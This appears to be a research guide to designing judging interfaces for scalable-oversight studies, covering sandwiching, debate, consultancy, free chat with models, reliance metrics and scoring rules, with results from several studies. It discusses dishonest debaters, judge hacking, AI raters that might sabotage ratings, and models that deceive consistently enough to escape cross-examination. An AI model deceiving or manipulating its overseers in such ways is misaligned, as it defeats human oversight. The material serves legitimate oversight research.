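# Designing the Interface for People Who Judge AI Models in Oversight Studies

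## What an oversight study measures and what its interface controls

In an oversight study, people judge an AI model's answers to questions they could not reliably settle alone. These people are called judges, though some papers call them raters, evaluators or overseers. The model may know more than they do, but it may also be wrong, and in some studies the researchers instruct it to argue for a false answer. The researchers know the correct answers and count how often the judges reach them. Judges learn nearly everything about a question through a screen, so the design of that screen is part of the experiment.

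The wider problem is scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. It already matters in training, because developers commonly adjust language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

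Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other AI models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) still expect people to stay involved, because people may continue to catch errors that AI raters miss, someone has to report changes in human values, and a capable enough AI rater might sabotage the rating. Weaker models may also be poor substitutes for people in experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people and weaker models debates between two AI systems. The people became more accurate, while the models mostly did not improve as much. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker AI judge to train a stronger model, but cautions that the two models had similar architectures and training data, and that a gap between people and a superhuman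 system may produce different failures.

### Sandwiching

An oversight study needs someone who knows whether the judges were right, but researchers are ultimately interested in situations where nobody knows. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one.

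Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design. The non-experts understand the task and try to do it well, but lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. The model has most of what they lack, but can't be relied on to use it faithfully. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result. In an example the paper takes from Cotra, people without clinical training try to get sound medical advice, and only sound advice, from a language model without consulting clinicians or medical textbooks. If clinicians then approve the advice, the method has worked in a case where someone could check, which is some evidence about cases where no one can.

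In the full version, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it does the task properly. The experts then review the outcome, and the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version, in which the judges talked to a fixed model without retraining it and an existing answer key replaced the experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also uses an answer key instead of experts. This makes a study much cheaper, but it restricts the questions to ones with definite answers, and it cannot show how well an expert would have done with the same model.

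The design also fails if the judges know too much. Bowman and colleagues had five participants on each of two tasks, and on each task one participant working alone beat the other four and the model. They excluded those two from the results because a model cannot help much with knowledge the judge already has.

### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

A study needs a protocol, a set of rules for who may tell the judge what. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable debaters argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who makes false claims will lose to an opponent who exposes them, and training models to win debates will push them towards honesty. This won't work if debaters can win by confusing the judge or exploiting the judge's biases, tactics that Carro and colleagues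 call judge hacking.

In consultancy, the judge hears from a single adviser, the consultant, with no opponent. The consultant argues for an answer the researchers have assigned, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the consultant before giving a verdict. Michael and colleagues introduced this as a worst-case version of RLHF, with deliberate dishonesty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. The main difference is the error rate, since few people would keep consulting a model that was wrong half the time.

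In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. Roger (2024) proposed this in *Open consultancy*, along with training the adviser to pick and defend whichever side it can make most convincing. Kenton and colleagues use the name with or without that training.

This difference between assigned and chosen answers changes how well a judge can score through blind trust. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% in ordinary consultancy, but 80% in open consultancy with a model that is right on 80% of questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that researchers should test whether an oversight protocol beats simple deference. They also point out that assigned answers cannot show whether judges become too ready to accept the model's real answer when they have seen it and expect it to be right. Assigned answers do have a statistical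 advantage. The consultant is wrong in half the cases, so the study can measure performance on those as precisely as on the rest.

### The hidden-text task

One reader of Cotra's post suggested creating the gap between judge and expert by taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or hiding relevant facts from them. Much of the research on debate has done this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The stories are about 5,000 words long and take 15 to 30 minutes to read. In the hidden-text version, the debaters or the consultant have the whole story, while the judge has only the question, the candidate answers, the arguments and any short passages they choose to quote.

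Michael and colleagues took their questions from the dataset's hard subset, where most annotators with 45 seconds of access to the story answered wrongly and all annotators with unlimited time answered correctly. They kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a debater could not settle the debate with one quotation. They used the option that annotators had most often marked as the best distractor as the false answer. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round of debate exposed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Outside knowledge was almost useless because the stories were science fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening credence, the probability assigned to an answer, was between 45% and 55%.

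Bowman and colleagues used the same dataset, but their judges could open the story and had five minutes per question, too little time to read it through.

Hiding a story from the judge makes for a clean but rather narrow experiment. Kenton and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will probably also differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so they added tasks where judge and debaters have the same material. Carro and colleagues also used no hidden text. Their debaters argued about ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror life and supersonic aircraft, in front of judges with no expertise in the field. People bring beliefs to such topics, so the researchers had to record each judge's answer before and after the debate.

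### Six choices in every interface

Two research groups can both run "debate on QuALITY" but give their judges quite different jobs. The interface determines six things, and the judging screen that Michael and colleagues built illustrates each.

1. What the judge sees. The transcript filled one panel, and a second panel collected the debaters' quotations in story order. The system held back each speech until both debaters had submitted theirs, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have been a clue.
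2. What the judge can ask. Judges could write to the debaters between rounds, which makes this an interactive protocol. Carro and colleagues' debate judges read a finished transcript instead, a static protocol.
3. What the judge can check. Yellow highlighting marked verified quotes, passages guaranteed to match the story word for word. The judge had no such guarantee for anything else a debater wrote.
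4. When the judge commits. Judges gave a credence before reading any argument, revised it each round and decided for themselves when to stop, at a small cost in points for every extra round.
5. How the judge enters the verdict. Here it was a split of probability between the two answers. Carro and colleagues asked for a choice and a separate confidence rating from 0 to 100.
6. What the system stores. A credence from every round shows when a judge changed sides. A final answer alone does not.

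A seemingly minor interface setting can change the verdicts a study records. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had participants review court cases and mark whether each legal requirement was satisfied. Two groups used websites that differed only in whether they displayed an AI assistant's recommendations and citations, which is a good way to isolate the effect of the display. Both websites also closed each case after ten minutes and marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a participant who ran out of time left the same verdict as one who had checked the file and approved it. Researchers could distinguish the two only if the website recorded which answers the timer had filled in.

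### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is judging worse with help than without it on cases where the AI is wrong. Under-reliance is staying wrong on cases where the AI is right. Jain and colleagues measured both by sorting cases according to whether the AI's verdict was correct and comparing assisted judges with a separate group who worked unassisted. The unassisted group is necessary because a case the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too, so a low score alone would be weak evidence of the help's effect. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that reaches a wrong verdict may still have shown the judge accurate evidence, which sorting by verdict doesn't capture.

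Comparing groups leaves open what happened within any single judgment. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had each person decide alone, then showed the AI's advice, then asked for a final decision. They calculate two ratios from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the judge started wrong and received correct advice, the share where the judge ended right.
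- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the judge started right and received wrong advice, the share where the judge ended right.

The first ratio measures how often judges whose own answer is wrong adopt correct advice, and the second measures how often judges whose own answer is right resist wrong advice. A judge who accepts all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while a judge who ignores the AI scores the reverse.

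Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the judge and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement doesn't show whether the judge relied on the AI. Other researchers count these cases. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found several conventions in use. The convention they call traditional ignores the judge's first decision. The table compares it with the two ratios.

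| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional label | Effect on Schemmer and colleagues' ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | none |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | none |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | lowers relative AI reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | raises relative AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | lowers relative self-reliance |
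| right | wrong | right | appropriate | raises relative self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | none |
| right | right | right | appropriate | none |

The conventions differ most in the top row. The traditional label counts a judge who was wrong before seeing any advice, and stayed wrong afterward, as over-reliant, even though the AI changed nothing.

Twenty of the 22 studies asked participants for an initial decision before showing them the AI's recommendation, which the ratios require. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that many real decisions begin with the recommendation already on the screen, and that people may anchor on their own first guess. Jain and colleagues review earlier work which found that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. A designer whose real system shows the AI's answer immediately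 may do better with a separate unassisted group.

### Why total accuracy is not enough

To see what these measures add, suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. Judges using screen A score 90% on the cases where the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. Judges using screen B score 80% on both.

| | AI right on 80 of 100 | AI right on 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting every AI answer | 80% | 60% |
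| Screen A | 72 + 8 = 80% | 54 + 16 = 70% |
| Screen B | 64 + 16 = 80% | 48 + 32 = 80% |

In the first column, judges using either screen are as accurate as they would be if they simply deferred to the AI, so a reader who saw only total accuracy would conclude that the choice of screen made no difference. But judges using screen A mostly follow the AI, while those using screen B do equally well whether the AI is right or wrong. When the AI gets worse, accuracy falls by ten points with screen A and doesn't change with screen B. Schoeffer and colleagues point out more generally that a change to the display can raise accuracy merely by getting people to accept more recommendations, without making them better at telling good ones from bad.

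The table doesn't show whether screen A causes over-reliance, because that depends on how the judges answered before seeing any advice. Suppose the same judges were initially right on 50 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and on 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. With advice, their overall accuracy rose from 62% to 80%, but on the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, they fell from 12 correct to 8. If nobody who started wrong on those cases recovered, relative self-reliance is 8 out of 12, or 67%. If the judges had instead started with 8 correct, the same final score of 40% on those cases would show no over-reliance.

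The second column is accurate only if judges behave the same way when the AI gets worse, and they may not. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones. Results at one level of AI accuracy are therefore only a rough guide to results at another.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, only 20 cases in a set of 100 can reveal over-reliance, and each of those moves the over-reliance score by five points. Schemmer and colleagues therefore chose cases so that the advice was wrong in half of them, even though their AI was 86% accurate overall. This gives a more precise estimate of how well people resist bad advice. But the judges also saw far more bad advice than the AI would normally give, and if they noticed, they may have been warier than in ordinary use.

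## Letting judges chat freely with the model

The simplest interface for an oversight study puts a chat window beside the question. The judge decides what to ask the model, how much of each reply to believe and when to stop. Bowman and colleagues used this design in 2022, and judges working with the model did much better than either the judges or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed those conversations and ran a harder test of their own. They concluded that the questioning probably accounted for less of the improvement than it first seemed to.

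### The chat window and its controls

In Bowman and colleagues' version, one pane held the chat and another held the question, four answer choices and a five-point confidence scale. The software did not pass the question to the model, so judges had to paste it in or put it in their own words. A reset button cleared the model's context (the text it uses to write a reply) but left the conversation on the judge's screen.

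Recchia and colleagues gave their judges more buttons:

| Control | What it does | What a judge can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Original Question | Sends the study's question to the model | Getting a direct answer without rewording the question by accident |
| Send | Sends whatever the judge has typed | Asking for definitions, facts, reasons or the case against an answer |
| Regenerate Response | Produces a new reply to the same message | Seeing whether the model gives the same answer twice |
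| Reset Conversation | Starts again with an empty context | Cross-examining the model without its earlier replies |

Two more buttons let the judge continue the conversation or end it and give a verdict.

The reset button is most useful for checking the model's answers. Both groups of researchers warned judges that the model tended not to contradict itself, so one mistake would often affect everything it wrote afterwards. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is therefore a weak test. A reset removes the earlier answer from the conversation, so a second answer that agrees with the first is slightly stronger evidence that both are right.

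A judge can also start a fresh conversation for each answer and ask the model whether that answer is true. If the model accepts two incompatible answers, at least one reply is wrong. Consistent replies are harder to interpret, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

### People and model together

Bowman and colleagues used two tasks. One was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other was QuALITY with a five-minute limit, where the software placed the story at the start of the chat. After the exclusions, four judges remained on each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model and then a different 100 without it. They earned an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers.

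| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Judges with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of the four assisted judges | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and the researchers kept the version that a second model scored highest. Judges who chatted with the model still beat this method by about ten points on both tasks.

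Their confidence rose too, and on MMLU they became overconfident. Their average confidence there went from 54% to 80%, and calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, doubled from 6 points to 12. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY, where judges could check the model's claims against the story, calibration error fell from 17 points to 7.

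After each question, the interface showed judges the correct answer, which made the job easier than real oversight would be. Bowman and colleagues did this so that judges could see which ways of questioning worked and would try more of them. The judges don't seem to have learned much from this feedback, though, as their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

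### How the judges questioned the model

The judges' notes and transcripts contain several strategies. On MMLU, judges found it useful to ask the model for facts and definitions before asking about the whole question. One judge wrote that this kept them from being primed by false answers.

For example, in one property law question, a landowner had sold farmland under a deed that limited later building to single-family houses on large lots, and the judge had to name this kind of restriction. The judge first described the case without the answer choices, and the model gave a term that wasn't among them. After a reset, the judge asked what three of the four choices meant, and then which of them would cover a restriction on lot size. After another reset, the judge pasted in the whole scenario with all four choices. The second and third attempts both led to "negative covenant", the correct answer.

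Judges also came to trust the model's isolated facts more than its long chains of reasoning, and they trusted its arithmetic least. They found that it readily accepted corrections. This helped when a judge had spotted a real error, but the model also went along with judges' misunderstandings. A judge who suggests a wrong answer may therefore mistake the model's agreement for confirmation.

A model can do harm by confirming a person's wrong answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied a live trivia contest in which skilled players worked with two AI teammates. When one teammate confirmed a wrong human answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Over-reliance was rare, at 1.7%.

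On QuALITY, judges mostly used the chat as a search tool. They asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story. Even when the model paraphrased, it often mentioned a name or object they could search for. This worked less well for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, and the model tended to invent things when answering them. Judges reset these conversations only 0.1 times per question on average, compared with 2.0 on MMLU, probably because of the five-minute limit.

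None of these strategies is safe. Bowman and colleagues include a conversation about a 1939 experiment on leadership, in which the judge had to say which style got the most work out of participants. The judge asked in separate conversations whether the answer was laissez-faire or authoritarian leadership, and the model said no to each. The judge then chose democratic leadership, but the correct answer was authoritarian. The model's explanations were inconsistent. In the first, it named democratic leadership as the most productive, and in the second, it ranked "participative" leadership first, above democratic. To notice this, the judge had to compare the explanations as well as the verdicts.

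### Whether the questioning caused the gain

Recchia and colleagues went back to the MMLU transcripts and found that longer conversations went with worse answers. The opposite might be expected if strategies like those above helped the judges beat the model, as Bowman and colleagues suggested. Judges sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent no messages, and significantly less accurate when they sent more than one or used the reset button. A replication that Bowman's team ran with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with an average of 3.6 messages on questions answered correctly and 5.8 on those answered wrong.

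Judges probably asked the model more about hard questions, which they were also more likely to get wrong, so this doesn't mean that asking more made them worse. But the pattern fits a simple strategy in which judges answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. Because people and models know different things, judges using this strategy can be more accurate than either they or the model would be alone, without ever detecting a mistake.

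A rough calculation shows how much the strategy could raise a judge's score. Suppose a judge knows 43% of the MMLU answers and guesses the rest. With four choices, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so the judge alone scores 43 + 14 = 57%. If the judge instead accepts the model's answer on the unknown 57%, and the model is right on 57% of those, the total becomes 43 + 33 = 76%, almost exactly what the assisted judges scored. Real judges don't know precisely which of their answers are right, and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard. Still, skilled questioning may not be needed to explain the assisted judges' score.

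On QuALITY, by contrast, judges had no time to read the story, so they rarely knew an answer in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy. The gain on QuALITY is therefore better evidence that chatting helped, but these judges could also check the source text.

If the MMLU gain came from pooling knowledge, it should shrink as models learn more of what people know. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) offers some support for this. Online workers chatted freely with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b about 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. People using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone on only 15% and worse on 57%.

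Chatting still improved participants' answers. Those who first answered without help corrected 54% of their wrong answers after the chat and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The model alone would often have done better than participants did after chatting.

More recent results are also mixed. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams of people and AI mostly beat people or AI alone on questions that called for both kinds of skill. The trials reviewed in *AI Consilium* (2026) are less encouraging, though they involved doctors, who bring considerable knowledge of their own. In a 2026 trial, doctors who used a model for a first or second opinion made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but showed no clear advantage over the model alone.

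### A test on questions the judges did not know

Recchia and colleagues designed their Study 1 so that judges could not rely much on their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers, one each from contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Before the experiment, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, the model that judges would chat with, each question directly. They called its answer the model's guess. Each judge received three questions on which the guess was right and one on which it was wrong.

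Judges first gave a probability for each answer, then chatted with the model, then gave their final probabilities. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and they could not consult other sources. A tutorial taught them the strategies from Bowman and colleagues' study, including how to cross-examine the model with the reset button. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

The study varied two things independently, which made four groups:

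- **Arguments.** Half the judges read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before starting to chat.
- **Incentives.** Half learned that they could earn a £6 bonus if another AI became at least ten percentage points more accurate by imitating their questioning. The other half were eligible too, but didn't know about the money.

Judges' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 71% after it. This was still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's guess. Judges who saw no arguments reached 69%, also significantly below the model's score. Those who saw arguments reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect.

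#### Log-odds and the shift towards the model

To measure how far the chat moved each judge, Recchia and colleagues converted probabilities to log-odds. For a probability p, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% gives 0, 75% gives 1.1, 90% gives 2.2 and 99% gives 4.6. Moving from 90% to 99% is a much bigger step on this scale than moving from 50% to 59%, because it takes much stronger evidence to justify. Complete certainty would give an infinite value, so the researchers treated answers of 0% and 100% as 1% and 99%.

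Judges moved towards the model's guess by an average of 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But a shift of 0.80 takes a judge who starts at 50% to 69% confidence in a false answer.

Reading arguments for both answers made judges more cautious. Their average shift towards the guess was 1.07, compared with 1.60 for judges who saw no arguments. A judge starting at 50% would therefore end at about 74% with the arguments and about 83% without them. Judges who read the arguments were also more accurate on questions where the guess was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy where it was right.

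This looks promising, but the researchers had not planned the comparison of accuracy on those questions in advance, and it uses only one question per judge. The planned test found that the arguments had no overall benefit to accuracy. It also did not show that they widened the gap between how far judges moved towards right guesses and how far they moved towards wrong ones. Some of the effect may be general caution about the model.

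#### The Brier score

The arguments also worsened the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between 1 and the probability a judge gave the correct answer. Lower scores are better. A judge who puts 90% on the correct answer scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, while one who puts 90% on the wrong answer leaves 10% for the correct one and scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. Always answering 50% gives 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared differences for both answers, which doubles every score on a question with two choices.

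The average was 0.329 without arguments and 0.376 with them. Recchia and colleagues don't state which version of the formula they used, so comparing the groups with each other is more informative than comparing either with 0.25.

Their explanation is that both groups were about equally accurate, but judges without arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. This kind of trust can improve a judge's Brier score. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who cannot spot errors and always puts 75% on the model's answer scores 0.19, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If the model's accuracy drops to 50%, the same judge scores 0.31. A study that reports Brier scores should therefore also report them separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

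### What good questioning looked like

Each of the 192 judges had one question on which the model's guess was wrong. On that question, 72 judges (37.5%) answered correctly, fewer than the half expected from tossing a coin. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations to find out how those judges had succeeded.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The judge drew out contradictions, pieced together information from different questions, or both | 40 |
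| The model supported the correct answer during the chat, despite its earlier wrong guess | 20 |
| The judge learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The judge seems to have entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
| The judge already knew the answer | 1 |
| The judge broke the rules and asked an outside source | 1 |

Only the 40 conversations in the top row look like oversight. In them, judges approached the question in several ways, noticed that the replies were inconsistent, and became less confident in the model's answer. Some then worked out the correct answer from the information they had gathered.

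Forty is a little over half of the successes and about a fifth of all the cases where the guess was wrong. The researchers read only successful conversations, so they could not say how often the same approach failed or how often a contradiction led a judge to reject a correct answer.

The other 32 successes, or 44%, are weak evidence of the judge's skill at questioning. In 20 of them, the judge may have just believed the model, which gave the judge the right answer after giving the researchers the wrong one. The answer changed either because the judge worded the question differently or because the model's replies vary by chance. The analysis still counts these judges as having resisted a wrong model.

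Chang and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They looked at questions that a model on its own had answered correctly in fewer than 5 of 50 attempts, but that a person got right while chatting with it. In 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o, the model had given the person the correct answer.

People chatting with a model can also do worse than the model alone. GPT-4o alone answered some questions correctly in all 50 attempts, but people who chatted with it got those questions wrong in over 300 conversations. The model gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong one in 21%. Often the person had asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number that a mathematics problem needed.

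Recchia and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 could copy good questioning. They gave it each judge's conversations and told it to imitate the judge's strategy on new questions, where its normal accuracy was 75%. The best result was 84.9%, just short of the ten-point gain required for the bonus, and came from imitating a judge who had held unusually long conversations. The researchers suspect that long conversations mainly gave the model more room to reconsider, much as asking it to reason step by step does. They also doubt that looking for contradictions will keep working, because a model that is consistently mistaken, or that deceives competently, may not contradict itself.

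### When to use free chat

Free chat is a good way to find out what judges do when nobody tells them how to proceed. The judges in Bowman and colleagues' study came up with their own strategies, some of which a tighter protocol might have prevented. Free chat also resembles ordinary chatbot use, which makes it a natural baseline for more structured methods. It works best when judges have something to check the model's answers against, such as the story in QuALITY.

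Free chat is a poor choice for measuring the effect of one particular piece of information or one way of presenting it, because two judges with the same question may read entirely different material, and one may never give the model the full question. Chang and colleagues found that only 34% of conversations followed the pattern of a person asking the question nearly as written, getting an answer and submitting it. A button that sends the original question helps, particularly if every judge has to press it at some point. Researchers should also label which answer the model supported in each conversation, because an answer collected beforehand may differ from the one the judge saw.

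The model may not keep to its assigned role either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had people make decisions after a chat in which another person or a language model argued for a randomly assigned position. The researchers dropped six questions on which the model had most often conceded to the person it was supposed to persuade.

When people were to chat live with each other, participants who waited three minutes without finding a partner were moved to the language model condition, where they made up 66 of the 141 decision-makers. Assignment to the two conditions was therefore no longer fully random, because it depended partly on the wait for a partner.

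Some designs keep the open conversation but add a safeguard. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second model reads the chat and can send the judge private advice before they reply. The judge then has to evaluate both models, so such a study needs to record whether the second model's advice was right.

A study could also separate checks from conversation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts a question as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of its requirements. If software picks one requirement at random and the judge checks it correctly against fixed records, a schedule with one conflict has at least a 1 in 20 chance of failing. A judge chatting freely might ask ten sensible questions and never reach the conflict, especially if the model's replies steer the conversation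 elsewhere. The study could let judges chat freely to understand the schedule, then have the software choose which requirements they must check before giving a verdict.

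## Setting fixed turns, length limits and a stopping rule

The software in debate studies usually controls some things that free chat leaves to the judge: who writes next, how much they can write and, in some studies, how many rounds there are. These settings affect accuracy, partly because judges who can stop whenever they like sometimes stop too soon.

### A debate turn by turn

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's student debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. A debate on their platform went like this:

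1. The judge reads the question and the two answers and enters a credence for each, along with any first thoughts.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge reads the two statements, updates the credence and writes to the debaters, perhaps with a question or a demand for evidence. The judge then either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round.
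4. Debater A replies, and then debater B replies after reading what A wrote. The judge sees neither reply until both are in, so writing time gives nothing away.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge stops. The last credence is the verdict, and the platform then shows everyone the correct answer.

A debater's speech or a judge's message can have up to 750 characters, or roughly 125 words. A consultant gets 1,500 characters, so the judge has as much to read per round as with two debaters. Debaters see the judge's comments and credence, so they know how much persuading they still have to do.

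In one published debate, the judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to some Cubans. Debater A defended the correct answer, that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. Debater B claimed that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge's confidence in the correct answer started at 50% and dropped to 30% after the opening statements, when the judge complained that A's evidence never mentioned arms. A pointed out in the next round that it did, and the judge apologised and moved to 60%. In the third round, A quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge noticed that B hadn't contested any of A's evidence, and ended the debate at 99%.

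If this judge had stopped after one round, a simple misreading would have made the verdict wrong. The judge blamed the mistake on their state of mind "last week", which also shows a drawback of letting people take their turns whenever they log in. This makes scheduling easier, but judges may come back to a debate they only half remember.

### Why the researchers chose these rules

Michael and colleagues settled most of the details in pilot debates among themselves.

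They made the opening statements simultaneous because a debater who speaks first can frame the question, and a dishonest debater who speaks second can build a story around what the honest one has said. When neither sees the other's opening, the dishonest debater has to come up with a convincing story alone. After the openings, the debaters take turns, because a debate is easier to follow when each speech answers the one before it.

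The pilots also included debates in which the judge said nothing and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had settled a point, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Nobody cleared up the judges' basic confusions. The debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. The researchers suspect the cause was the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining how an argument looks to someone who doesn't know what you know.

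Writers often didn't use all the space that longer limits gave them, but shorter limits sometimes made it hard to write a coherent argument.

These trials were informal, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for them. The silent-judge version both removed the judge's questions and let the debaters decide when to stop, so we can't tell from the pilots which change caused the trouble.

Carro and colleagues instead had both debaters write simultaneously in every round, because their earlier work had found that the second speaker can gain an advantage with the judge by answering the first within the same round. The disadvantage is that neither debater can answer what the other writes in the last round, whereas taking turns leaves only the last speaker's argument unanswered.

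Simultaneous writing also doesn't remove every effect of order, because one speech still has to appear above the other on the screen. Carro and colleagues dealt with this by producing each of their 100 debates in two versions, with the arguments swapped.

### Charging the judge for each round

If a debate could go on forever, the debaters could eventually quote the whole story, and the judge would know as much as they did. Michael and colleagues wanted to know what judges could do with limited time and attention, so they made each round cost something. The judge's score was

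S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. For the debate about Pashkov, counting the opening statements as the first round, the judge's possible scores were:

| Judge stops | Credence in the correct answer | log₂(p) | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
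| Before any arguments | 50% | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| After round 1 | 30% | −1.74 | 0.05 | −1.79 |
| After round 2 | 60% | −0.74 | 0.10 | −0.84 |
| After round 3 | 99% | −0.01 | 0.15 | −0.16 |

Judges were paid hourly, so the score didn't affect their pay. Instead, they competed on a leaderboard of average scores. To help them choose a credence, the screen had a bar chart of the scores they would receive depending on which answer was correct.

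#### Why honest answers score best

The formula is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that judges get the best expected score by entering exactly what they believe. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of an answer. Entering 70% gives an expected score, before the penalty, of

0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = −0.88.

Entering 90% to look decisive gives

0.7 × log₂(0.9) + 0.3 × log₂(0.1) = −1.10.

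In general, if the judge believes the probabilities q but enters p, the expected loss is

Σ q log₂(q / p).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. The length penalty makes no difference here, because at any given point in the debate it is the same whatever the judge enters.

Only the final credence counts towards the score, but Michael and colleagues argue that judges have no reason to misreport the earlier ones either. However, debaters can see the earlier credences, so a judge might understate their confidence to make a debater produce more evidence. This could distort a round-by-round analysis of credences.

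#### When another round is worth paying for

The scores are in bits, and one bit is the information needed to settle a question on which the judge is at 50%. A judge whose credence p is well calibrated has an expected score, before the penalty, of

p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A calibrated judge's expected log score is −1 bit at 50% confidence and −0.47 bits at 90%. Another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to raise this score by more than 0.05 bits.

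For a judge at 50% confidence, another round justifies the penalty only if it moves them to at least about 63% for one answer or the other. At 90%, an increase to 92% is enough, and the researchers chose the penalty partly on this basis. Above 99.5%, no round can justify the penalty, even one that settles the question. The penalty was therefore quite low. A judge who cared only about the score would have stopped when almost certain, or when the debaters seemed to have nothing useful to add.

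### How much the rounds were worth

Michael and colleagues also ran consultancies, as well as versions of both debate and consultancy in which GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant. The judges were human in every version.

| | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
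| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
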